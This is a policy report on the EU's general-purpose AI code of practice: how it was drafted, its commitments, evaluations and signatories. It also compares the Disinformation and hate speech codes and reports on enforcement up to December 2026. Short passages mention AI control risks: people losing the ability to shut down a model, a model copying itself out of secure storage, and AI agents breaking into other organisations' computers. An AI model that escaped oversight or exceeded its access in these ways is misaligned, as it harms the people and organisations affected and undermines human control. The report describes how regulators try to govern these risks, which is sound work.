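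In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. The mission called the code excessively burdensome and also pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. In early July, the heads of leading European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in both the Act and the code, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The Commission did not grant a pause.

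The process was least visible to outsiders in its last four months. Another round of written comments and meetings followed the third draft, but the AI Office published no further draft before the final text. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent around the time of the third draft. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end. The whistleblower measure was dropped in this period, so the public never had a chance to comment on its removal.

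The chairs were independent in the sense that no developer employed them or approved their wording. Developers could not outvote the chairs, but they could refuse to sign. The largest developers had bargaining power because a code signed only by small companies would have been a failure for both the chairs and the Commission. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the large developers, and expected the drafters to offer them just enough to get their signatures. The platforms had the same power in 2018 and 2022, but they also wrote the text, so they could remove a measure without persuading anyone outside the industry.

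### The AI Office and its consultants

The chairs also depended on the AI Office, which had appointed them. The office decided who could participate, wrote the consultation questions, planned the drafting rounds and gave legal advice, sometimes with the Commission's copyright unit. The Commission called the office's role "pivotal".

The second draft contains a rare public sign of disagreement between the AI Office and the chairs. In a separate box, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that the drafters' views on it might fit better in the Office's own guidelines. The chairs still kept a list of risks in the third draft. Peukert also writes that the Commission did not always welcome the chairs' drafts. The chairs evidently had some freedom, but the Commission would later have to decide whether their text was adequate, and they could not ignore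 its legal advice for long.

Member states had less influence, even though three of them had been the first to suggest codes for AI developers. The AI Board and its group on general-purpose models began work only at the end of 2024, after the drafting had started. The European Parliament, which Article 56 does not mention, took part in consultations on every draft.

The AI Office also awarded a contract for outside help to two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. CEPS's paying corporate members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

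The AI Office had described the contractors' work as logistical, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, they also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. If so, their ties to AI companies matter more, because the thirteen unpaid chairs could hardly read every comment from hundreds of organisations in a few weeks, and whoever summarised the comments could decide which points the chairs saw. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any comment that the contractors distorted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

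On 4 June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, as its own tender conditions required. In 2020 the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about similar contracts. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that were open in spring 2026. None concerned the contractors, so by then the complaint had either ended or never led to an inquiry.

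Another of the three inquiries concerns transparency and accountability in the development of AI standards. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), asked the Commission how it monitors the bodies that write them. Companies have a strong position in those bodies too, because their employees often sit on the committees, and a requirement of consensus does not show who persuaded whom.

Some outside observers judged the drafting of the AI code more favourably. Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, calls the process transparent and inclusive, and a model other governments could learn from. It also recommends a public report on what went wrong, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies. Torchio and Goodger think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully, although it became less transparent towards the end.

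### Who answers for the text?

Peukert argues that this way of drafting spreads responsibility so widely that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. The chairs wrote the text, the developers decided whether to sign it, and the Commission and the AI Board decided whether it was adequate. No one controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. Because signing and approval took only about three weeks after publication, Peukert infers that the text of 10 July was already within the limits that each of the main parties had set.

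This gave the code broad support. Leading members of the European Parliament called it a compromise that "retains core protections". But it can be hard to find out who weakened a particular measure. The chairs may not discuss it, the companies can say they only commented, and the Commission can say independent experts wrote the text. Responsibility for the Disinformation Code was easier to establish because the signatories wrote it and accepted it as their own.

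The AI Act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models consume, but the code appears to excuse them in certain circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission answered that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Lagodinsky then went to the Ombudsman, arguing that an exemption for missing energy data violates the Act.

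The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code, and to meet her office by 20 March. She also asked how it would decide whether to give the code general validity, a power the Digital Omnibus removed in July. The inquiry was still open that spring.

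If the Commission is right, it can reject the whole code over one faulty exemption or leave the exemption in place, but it cannot correct the wording. The chairs finished their work in July 2025, so the next chance to change the wording is the code's review, due by 2027.

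## From July 2025: the AI code's commitments and its signatories

The final AI code has twelve commitments, compared with 44 in the Disinformation Code. The transparency and copyright chapters have one each and are open to every developer of a general-purpose model. The other ten are in the safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from the chairs who wrote it. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

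The number could grow, because the law presumes systemic risk above a fixed amount of computing power and developers keep using more. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the threshold at about 33. The chairs warned that there could be hundreds within a few years and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to limit the chapter to the most advanced models.

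### Transparency and copyright

Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form for each model and keeps it up to date. According to Farrell and Emborg, the form covers the model's licence, technical specifications, intended uses, training data, computing power and energy use. The developer keeps the information for at least ten years and provides it on request to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. A company that makes hospital software, for example, can ask about the limits of the model it uses. The code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require them to, and journalists have no right to request it.

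The copyright chapter has five measures. A signatory adopts a copyright policy and assigns responsibility for it within the company. Its web crawlers may collect only lawfully accessible content and must avoid websites that authorities have flagged for copyright infringement. They must also obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. The remaining two measures cover infringing output from the model and a contact point where rightsholders can complain.

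Signatories also promise to publish information about the crawlers they use. A newspaper that wants to block one company's crawler needs the crawler's name to list it in its robots.txt file. The AI Office discussed the promise to publish this information with signatories in July 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Following this chapter helps a developer show that it has the copyright policy the AI Act requires. The courts still decide whether the developer has infringed anyone's copyright, as Prović, a policy officer at the AI Office, points out.

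### The safety framework

A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company will assess and reduce the risks of all its models. It must always examine four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
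- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for others, such as risks to democratic processes or public mental health.

For each of the four, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. In biology, the first tier might be a model that explains what is already in textbooks, and the second a model that helps a beginner make a known pathogen. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. In the framework, the company describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a document could look like for an imaginary developer.

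The company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This assessment must include a safety margin, for instance because tests may have underestimated the model. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model, and if necessary keep it off the market or withdraw it.

The company decides what counts as acceptable, although it must justify its criteria to the AI Office. Platforms similarly set their own benchmarks under the Disinformation Code. A cautious developer and a reckless one could both keep this commitment with quite different thresholds, unless the AI Office challenges the reckless one's reasoning.

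Some companies want a "marginal-risk" clause, which would let a developer consider releasing a more dangerous model if its competitors had already done so. Such a clause weakens the commitment, because the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else. Signatories discussed these clauses at the July 2026 meeting of their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Uuk reports that the Office would accept them only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards.

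The company must complete its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it. It then reviews the framework at least once a year, and the review covers any cases where it failed to follow its own procedures.

### The model report

The framework describes a company's general procedures, while a Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model. The company must use the report to explain how it built the model, how it intends the model to behave, and what safeguards it has and their limitations. It must also include all test results that help to explain the systemic risks, justify releasing the model, and state what would make that justification invalid. For example, a company that argues its model is safe because the model cannot search the internet would have to reconsider before adding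 a search tool.

The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the code does not give it a veto. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version in the meantime with its reasons for releasing the model. People could therefore be using a new model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results.

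A company must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or a better testing method. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators must also test a model before release, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no other reason to expect a material increase in risk. A model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as the reference, even if it was never assessed under the code, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

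The second exception applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified evaluators. It can then release the model without outside tests, but must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The exception is understandable because few organisations have the expertise for this work.

Evaluators may not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. Where appropriate, they must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise, tests of a model trained to refuse questions about viruses may miss information that someone could obtain by getting around the safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

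After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could become an important source of public information about a model's risks, since most of what the company writes goes only to the AI Office.

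### From one measure to a company's report

Measure 7.3 requires a company to document its tests in the model report, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

A developer might test whether its model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus by giving it 200 questions and having virologists grade the answers. In its report, the developer would describe the questions and the grading, compare the score with human results where available, and explain how it got the model's best performance. It would also attach five randomly chosen questions with the model's answers.

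A biologist at the AI Office can read the answers and judge whether the grading was fair. If the model scored badly because a software fault cut its answers short, the score is weak evidence about its knowledge of viruses. If five samples are not enough, the Office can ask for more.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except those required by national security law. The company must publish a high-level summary of the results and safeguards only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Companies have good reason to withhold answers about growing viruses, but under the same rule they can also avoid disclosing that a test was badly designed.

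Measure 6.2 of the Disinformation Code, on labelling political ads, has almost the opposite strengths. Platforms report how many ads they labelled in each member state, and anyone can read the figures on the code's public website and compare them across years and platforms. But the figures leave out political ads that platforms failed to label, and there is no random sample in which to look for them.

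The AI code thus lets officials check a company's claims in a way the Disinformation Code does not. It gives the public less information than the Disinformation Code does, and because developers can choose different tests, even officials may find the results hard to compare. If the AI Office doesn't have time to read the samples, nobody outside the company and its evaluators is likely to notice a problem with the tests.

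### Incidents

When a model is involved in a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

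The company has to report even if it only has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. The deadline runs from when it learns of the model's involvement, so a company that discovers six months after a power grid shutdown that its model helped to cause it still has two days to report. To make late discoveries less likely, signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

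The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report analysing the causes is due within 60 days of resolution. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and the code does not require the company to publish them.

### Who is responsible inside the company

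Commitment 8 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A large developer could give oversight to a board committee. The head of research, whose department creates the risk, would own and manage it. A chief risk officer would monitor that work and could not also run research or product development. The head of internal audit would report to the board on whether the arrangement was adequate. A company whose arrangement meets the code's detailed conditions is presumed to have fulfilled this measure, but is not thereby presumed to comply with the AI Act.

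Companies were apparently still unsure what this meant more than a year later. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. It focused on the division of responsibilities because clarification was most needed there.

The same commitment contains the remaining whistleblower rules. Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of what that could involve, one of which is not retaliating against employees who report risks to the authorities. The code also refers to the EU's whistleblower directive, but Prović notes that the directive probably would not protect employees outside the EU, including those in the United States. The chairs considered the existing legal protection too limited. In their statement, they recommended that the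 AI Office set up a channel for anonymous reports about AI.

### Approval and the first signatures

Companies could begin signing before they knew whether the code would have any legal effect. OpenAI and Mistral had committed to it by 17 July 2025, a week after publication. Someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, must submit the form. By signing, a company signals its "intent to adhere" to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

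On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board each found the code adequate. In its opinion, the Commission reviewed the twelve commitments and the duties they address, including documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). The Commission also published the first list of signatories that day.

Twenty-six companies signed the whole code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as small firms little known outside the industry. Farrell and Emborg observed that most developers of the most advanced models had signed, apart from Meta and companies based in China.

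Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July that the company would not sign. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His claim that it went beyond the Act has some merit, since Article 55 does not mention risk officers or board committees. His objection about legal uncertainty is weaker, because a developer without the code has only the Act's few lines to work from.

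Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules overreach and thought other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation.

The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline to sign, although the Commission had made signing the easier choice.

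### The list in late 2026

Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and the French software company LINAGORA joined later. By April 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories, plus xAI.

By September the European Commission listed only 21 signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA were still on the list. The other eleven were WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Cohere, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. The Commission still listed xAI separately for the safety chapter, and Meta was still absent.

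AI Studio Delta was new to the list, and eight names had disappeared: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that did not provide a general-purpose model. None of the largest developers had left, so the code probably covered about as much of the market as before.

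Only some of the 21 signatories have duties under the safety chapter. The chairs named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers of models with systemic risk. A company without such a model can apply the chapter voluntarily, but it has to specify which models it will apply it to.

### Three codes in practice

The Commission confirmed in July 2025 that companies could choose which of the code's three chapters to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out from parts of EU*. The chapters have different authors and cover different legal duties, and the Commission published them as separate documents.

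xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters, the one on safety. The AI Act has no rule on partial signing. A court is unlikely to decide soon whether it is allowed, because xAI got the choice it wanted and the Commission, which accepted it, has no reason to sue.

A company that does not sign up to a chapter of the code must show by other means that it meets the duties the chapter covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. xAI may therefore have to explain, measure by measure, how its copyright policy differs from the copyright chapter it rejected.

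Platforms that sign the Disinformation Code can choose which measures to commit to, but all developers that sign a given chapter of the AI code make the same commitments. A developer that signs the safety chapter, for example, cannot accept incident reporting and refuse outside evaluation. The AI code's list of signatories is therefore more informative than the Disinformation Code's.

Signatories cannot drop individual measures, so a company that finds one unacceptable may refuse to sign the whole chapter. The wording of the safety chapter still leaves signatories a good deal of freedom, because it often calls for "appropriate" measures and a developer can argue for a narrow interpretation of that word.

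### Leaving the code

A signatory may withdraw from the AI code at any time, according to the European Commission, so the code is no harder to leave than the Disinformation Code. A developer that withdraws is in the same legal position as one that never signed.

Companies can also leave when the text changes. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories will be invited to sign each updated version. If the next version restored strong protection for whistleblowers, for example, a developer could refuse to sign it. The largest companies will therefore have some bargaining power at every revision, as they did when the original was drafted.

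The Commission also acknowledged that new signatories would need time to implement some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, and said it would not necessarily treat a delay as a broken commitment. It would assume the company was acting in good faith and help it comply.

### A second code, for AI-generated content

The AI Office used the same design for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. Work began in November 2025, and independent experts appointed by the Office again wrote the text after consulting companies and other groups. The Commission published the final version in June 2026 (Curierul Național, *Cod de bune practici privind transparența conținutului generat de inteligența artificială*, 2026), less than two months before the duties it covers began to apply on 2 August.

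The code covers two obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act. The company behind an image generator must add a mark that software can detect, such as an invisible watermark. A company that uses the generator to make a deepfake, such as a realistic video of a politician giving a speech they never gave, must tell viewers that it is artificial.

By 31 July more than 180 organisations had signed, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This is many times the number that signed the AI code, but far more companies use generative AI than develop general-purpose models. The advertising group Dentsu (2026) announced in August that it had also signed.

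Having many advertisers and publishers as signatories can make visible labels more common. The invisible marks have to come from the companies whose systems generate the content, so for that part of the code, which developers have signed matters more than the total number of signatories.

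## 2024 to 2026: evidence on whether platforms keep their commitments

The platforms that signed the 2022 Disinformation Code published their first reports under it in early 2023. Researchers have since scored two rounds of these reports, and auditors began checking commitments under the hate speech code in 2025. Most of this evidence is about whether companies reported what they had promised to report, with much less about what they did.

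### The first reports

In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) scored the early 2023 reports of Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, which total 859 pages. For each measure, two coders independently judged whether the company had answered the questions in full and supplied the requested figures, and rated the response overall as 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The lead authors settled any disagreements.

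The average score was 1.9, and only Google scored above 2. Companies gave an incomplete description for 55% of the measures that required one, and left out at least some data for 64% of those that required figures. Without Twitter, whose report had many empty sections, the shares fall to 49% and 58%. The coders marked an answer as incomplete if it lacked even one detail, so an incomplete answer was not necessarily blank.

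Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools that help users think critically about what they read, Instagram described a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Some of the figures were also doubtful. LinkedIn's count of fake followers was a count of fake accounts that had followed at least one profile or page, so an account that followed 500 profiles counted once. TikTok put fake accounts at 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% for its platforms. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's number implausibly low but did not investigate it.

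The political advertising section scored best, with an average of 2.2 and no missing figures. But Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter had opted out of most of it because they ban political ads. The study did not test whether they enforced those bans, and earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement insufficient.

### The first half of 2024

In June 2025 EDMO, the network of researchers and fact-checkers, published a second evaluation, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025). It covers the reports on Facebook, Instagram, Bing, LinkedIn, Google Search, YouTube and TikTok for January to June 2024. It examines eight commitments on helping users, researchers and fact-checkers, and leaves out advertising and fake accounts. Two reviewers per service used a fixed grid to rate how complete and verifiable the information was, and compared companies' claims with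 outside sources where they could.

The evaluation rates each of the four companies once per commitment. Of the 32 ratings, four are "high", sixteen "partial" and twelve "low". All eight of Microsoft's ratings are "low", though Botan and Meyer caution that its services have a particular risk profile.

| Company | Incomplete descriptions, early 2023 | Missing figures, early 2023 | Average score (1 to 3), early 2023 | High / partial / low ratings, first half of 2024 |
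|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 | 2 / 4 / 2 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 | 0 / 6 / 2 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 | 0 / 0 / 8 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 | 2 / 6 / 0 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | Had left the code |

The two studies used different scales and covered different parts of the code, so the table cannot show whether a company improved. The studies are also not fully independent of each other, because Park worked for EDMO and Meyer had contributed to the first study.

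EDMO also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries on how useful the platforms' efforts were, and their answers sometimes contradicted the ratings of the reports. TikTok earned a "high" rating for its commitment on access to data, partly because it documented how researchers could apply and published uptake figures for each member state, but the experts rated its support for research "poor". They rated Meta's support "excellent", although Meta got only "partial" or "low" ratings on the three research commitments.

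The survey records the impressions of people who belong to EDMO's network or work with it, so it doesn't settle which company helped researchers more. But it does show why a score for a company's own report needs careful reading. The score can establish that a company broke its commitment to provide a figure, but not that a reported figure is true or that the programme behind it works. A company with a large compliance department may score better than one that does more but reports less of it.

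A good score is also a poor predictor of what the company will do next. Google received its two "high" ratings for cooperating with fact-checkers and for using their work in its services, but by January 2025 it was objecting to fact-checks there.

### Looking past the reports

Fact-checkers were harsher. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network reviewed the largest companies' reports in January 2024 and accused some of the companies of misrepresenting their policies to appear to be keeping their commitments (EFCSN 2024). The network's members have a financial interest, but they deal with the platforms directly and are well placed to know whether a platform uses their work.

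Researchers at TU Dortmund University compared what Meta and TikTok had promised with what happened on their services during the 2024 European elections and two German state elections. *CoP Monitor 2024 Published*, from GADMO, the German-Austrian branch of EDMO, lists calls to vote posted on platforms that officially ban political advertising, and deepfakes that defamed political opponents. These cases show that the platforms' policies sometimes failed, but they don't show how often that happened.

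The code's structural indicators were meant to measure how common disinformation is on each platform. The signatories were supposed to publish them within nine months of signing in 2022, but missed the deadline. A company called TrustLab ran a pilot in three countries, searching platforms for keywords linked to disinformation and calculating what share of the results was false or misleading. Mündges and Park objected that most people find content by scrolling through a personalised feed rather than searching for keywords.

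*SIMODS Report 2* (2026), by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, has better data. It compares two waves of measurements that used the same method on several platforms, and concludes that their permissiveness towards misleading content appears to be persistent. On X, accounts that repeatedly share such content were gaining followers about 3.5 times as fast as high-credibility accounts. Science Feedback treats X as an exception in this respect. X is also the large platform that left the code, but its new owner changed much else about the service, so the difference is only weak evidence that the code restrains other platforms.

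### The first audits of a code

Auditors first examined commitments under a DSA code in 2025. Seven very large platforms had signed the revised hate speech code, and Compact reports that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube included the results in that year's audit reports. TikTok had not yet included the commitments, and X did not report on them individually.

The overall opinions in these audits are weak evidence of whether platforms keep their commitments under the code. Of the 21 platforms that published reports on time, 19 received a negative opinion, because failing one obligation can make the whole opinion negative. A platform could keep every promise about hate speech and still get a negative opinion because of its advertising archive. But KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, found that 79% of the individual conclusions were positive, up from 72% the year before,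 and that the negative share had fallen from 11% to 6%. These figures cover the DSA audits as a whole, so they are not a pass rate for code commitments.

KPMG adds that the Commission's investigations constrained the overall conclusions. Auditors disagree about how to treat subjects the Commission is already investigating. In X's first audit, FTI Consulting gave negative opinions on risk assessment and mitigation while the Commission was investigating both. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), this broke with a norm that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. If auditors hold back in such cases, their reports are least informative where the Commission already suspects a breach. This could also affect the Disinformation Code, because the Commission's investigation of Meta, opened in April 2024, covers disinformation campaigns.

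YouTube and X signed the same hate speech code, but their audits turned out differently. EY, which had also audited Google the year before, finished its report on YouTube on 27 August 2025. The code, which applies to no other Google service, had become a DSA code only on 20 January, and the audit year ended on 31 May, so EY had just over four months of conduct to judge. The report did at least cover YouTube's commitments under the code as a separate subject.

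X replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, while the other platforms kept their auditors. BDO's audit ran to 30 June 2025 and, according to X (2025), covered all "applicable and auditable obligations and commitments". Because X did not report on individual commitments, outsiders cannot tell which ones it kept, even though its commitments on hate speech nominally received the same scrutiny as YouTube's.

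The first audits of the Disinformation Code belong to the next cycle, which covers 2025 to 2026. Companies had not published all the reports by 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the year's risk assessments and audits in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They traced age checks, generative AI, scams and the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors through the filings of twelve services. Audit evidence on the Disinformation Code is therefore only just emerging, more than four years after companies signed it.

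These audits will leave out the measures a platform has declined. Measure 1.5, for example, would give independent auditors access to a platform's data to confirm what it reports about disinformation and advertising revenue. In its March 2026 report under the code, TikTok said it "did not subscribe to this measure" and referred to its January 2025 list of commitments.

### Monitoring hate speech again

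Outside organisations still test the hate speech code by reporting posts, without telling the platform it is a test, and recording the response. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) covers testing from early November to mid-December 2025. All twelve signatories agreed to take part, but only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant reports.

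All five reviewed a majority of the reports within 24 hours, as they had promised. The Commission defined a majority as at least 50%, which is lower than the two-thirds that Agence Europe had reported when the Commission recognised the code.

Every platform except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classified them as errors. Many of the errors seem to come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel. How the Commission counts such cases could decide whether a platform passes. A platform that reviews 45 of 100 reports within a day fails, but if 20 of the other 55 came through the wrong channel and are excluded, it has reviewed 45 of 80, or 56%, and passes.

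The Commission also changed the method so much that it does not consider the results comparable with those of the seven earlier exercises. The series therefore cannot show whether recognition under the DSA reversed the slowdown of 2020 to 2022.

### Codes in the Commission's decisions

Five of the Commission's most prominent actions under the DSA all concern duties in the law itself:

- It fined X in December 2025.
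- It fined AliExpress €550 million in a case about illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products.
- It accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency.
- On 30 November 2026 it accepted binding commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.
- On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements.

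None of these cases concerned a broken commitment in a DSA code. The last is closest to how a code is supposed to work, because it concerns risk assessment and mitigation under Articles 34 and 35. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission proposed measures such as verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. A code on scams could have included those measures and given the Commission a benchmark, but the two recognised codes cover other subjects.

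Commitments are much more binding in a settlement than in a code. Meta and TikTok cannot simply drop the commitments they made in their settlements, although they could drop commitments under the Disinformation Code. Meta must carry out its new commitments within four months, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. TikTok's deadlines range from two to twelve months, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

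The Commission's investigation of Meta's handling of disinformation campaigns would be a natural first use for the Disinformation Code. Fact-checking could be another. In 2026 a social media rumour that the border was open helped to set off a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people into Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa. That August the EU told Meta and TikTok to do more monitoring and fact-checking (The Jakarta Post, *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking*, 2026). But many of the largest platforms had declined to sign the code's fact-checking chapter, which makes the code less useful for judging platforms' conduct in this kind of crisis.

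### Have audits changed what platforms do?

The rise in positive audit conclusions may reflect real improvements, but companies may also have learned what documents auditors want to see. Individual cases are less encouraging. X changed auditors after a critical report. It may have had other reasons, but the change shows that platforms can replace auditors they are unhappy with. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

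Scam ads on Meta's platforms provide a longer test of the annual cycle of risk assessments and audits. The Commission found that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual assessments. Auditors were examining Meta's compliance during the same period, but any recommendations they made did not solve the problem before the Commission stepped in.

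There is better evidence that official documents change how companies assess risks. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the Commission's 2025 guidelines, and Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Like the codes, the guidelines are not binding, so a recognised code might influence risk assessments in the same way. However, listing a risk in an assessment does not by itself protect children.

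The clearest change in companies' behaviour under the codes came before the audits, when they shortened their lists of commitments. This left auditors with less to check, but companies were probably more sincere about the commitments that remained, since they had little reason to leave one on the list if they expected to fail an audit on it.

### Too recent to judge?

There is a good case for waiting before judging whether platforms keep their commitments. Both studies of the Disinformation Code cover periods before it had any status under the DSA, when a company that ignored it faced little more than bad publicity. The code became auditable only in July 2025, and Interface pointed out that auditing code commitments was new.

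Enforcement is also slow. The Commission took two years and seven months to go from opening its case against Meta to issuing preliminary findings on scam ads. At that pace, a case opened on the day the Disinformation Code took effect would reach preliminary findings in February 2028. The lack of a prominent decision based on the code by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the Commission will never use it.

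But the defence doesn't excuse every failure. Companies promised in 2022 to supply figures for each member state, which they could have done without an auditor or a new law. The structural indicators were also due long before recognition. If platforms now report better data because auditors check it, recognition will have made a difference, but the earlier failures are still fair evidence of what companies do when they expect no consequences.

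Some faults won't disappear with time. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that studies disinformation, argues that the code defines neither success nor failure. In its example, a platform prevents ten harmful incidents, which is excellent if ten were likely but much less impressive if a hundred were. Counts of deleted posts or banned accounts don't show how many incidents were likely, so an auditor can confirm that the counts are exact and still not know how well the platform did.

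EU DisinfoLab also noted in July 2026 that the European Board for Digital Services had not mentioned the code at its latest meeting. The Board shares responsibility for monitoring the code, though one omission proves little. The Commission has invited signatories and others to help identify gaps before the 2026 round of hate speech monitoring. If the Commission keeps the 2025 method, the 2026 round will be the first since the code's recognition that outsiders can compare with an earlier one.

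## August to December 2026: the AI code under enforcement

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. By mid-October it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had signed the whole AI code. In early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both.

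### A year of duties without fines

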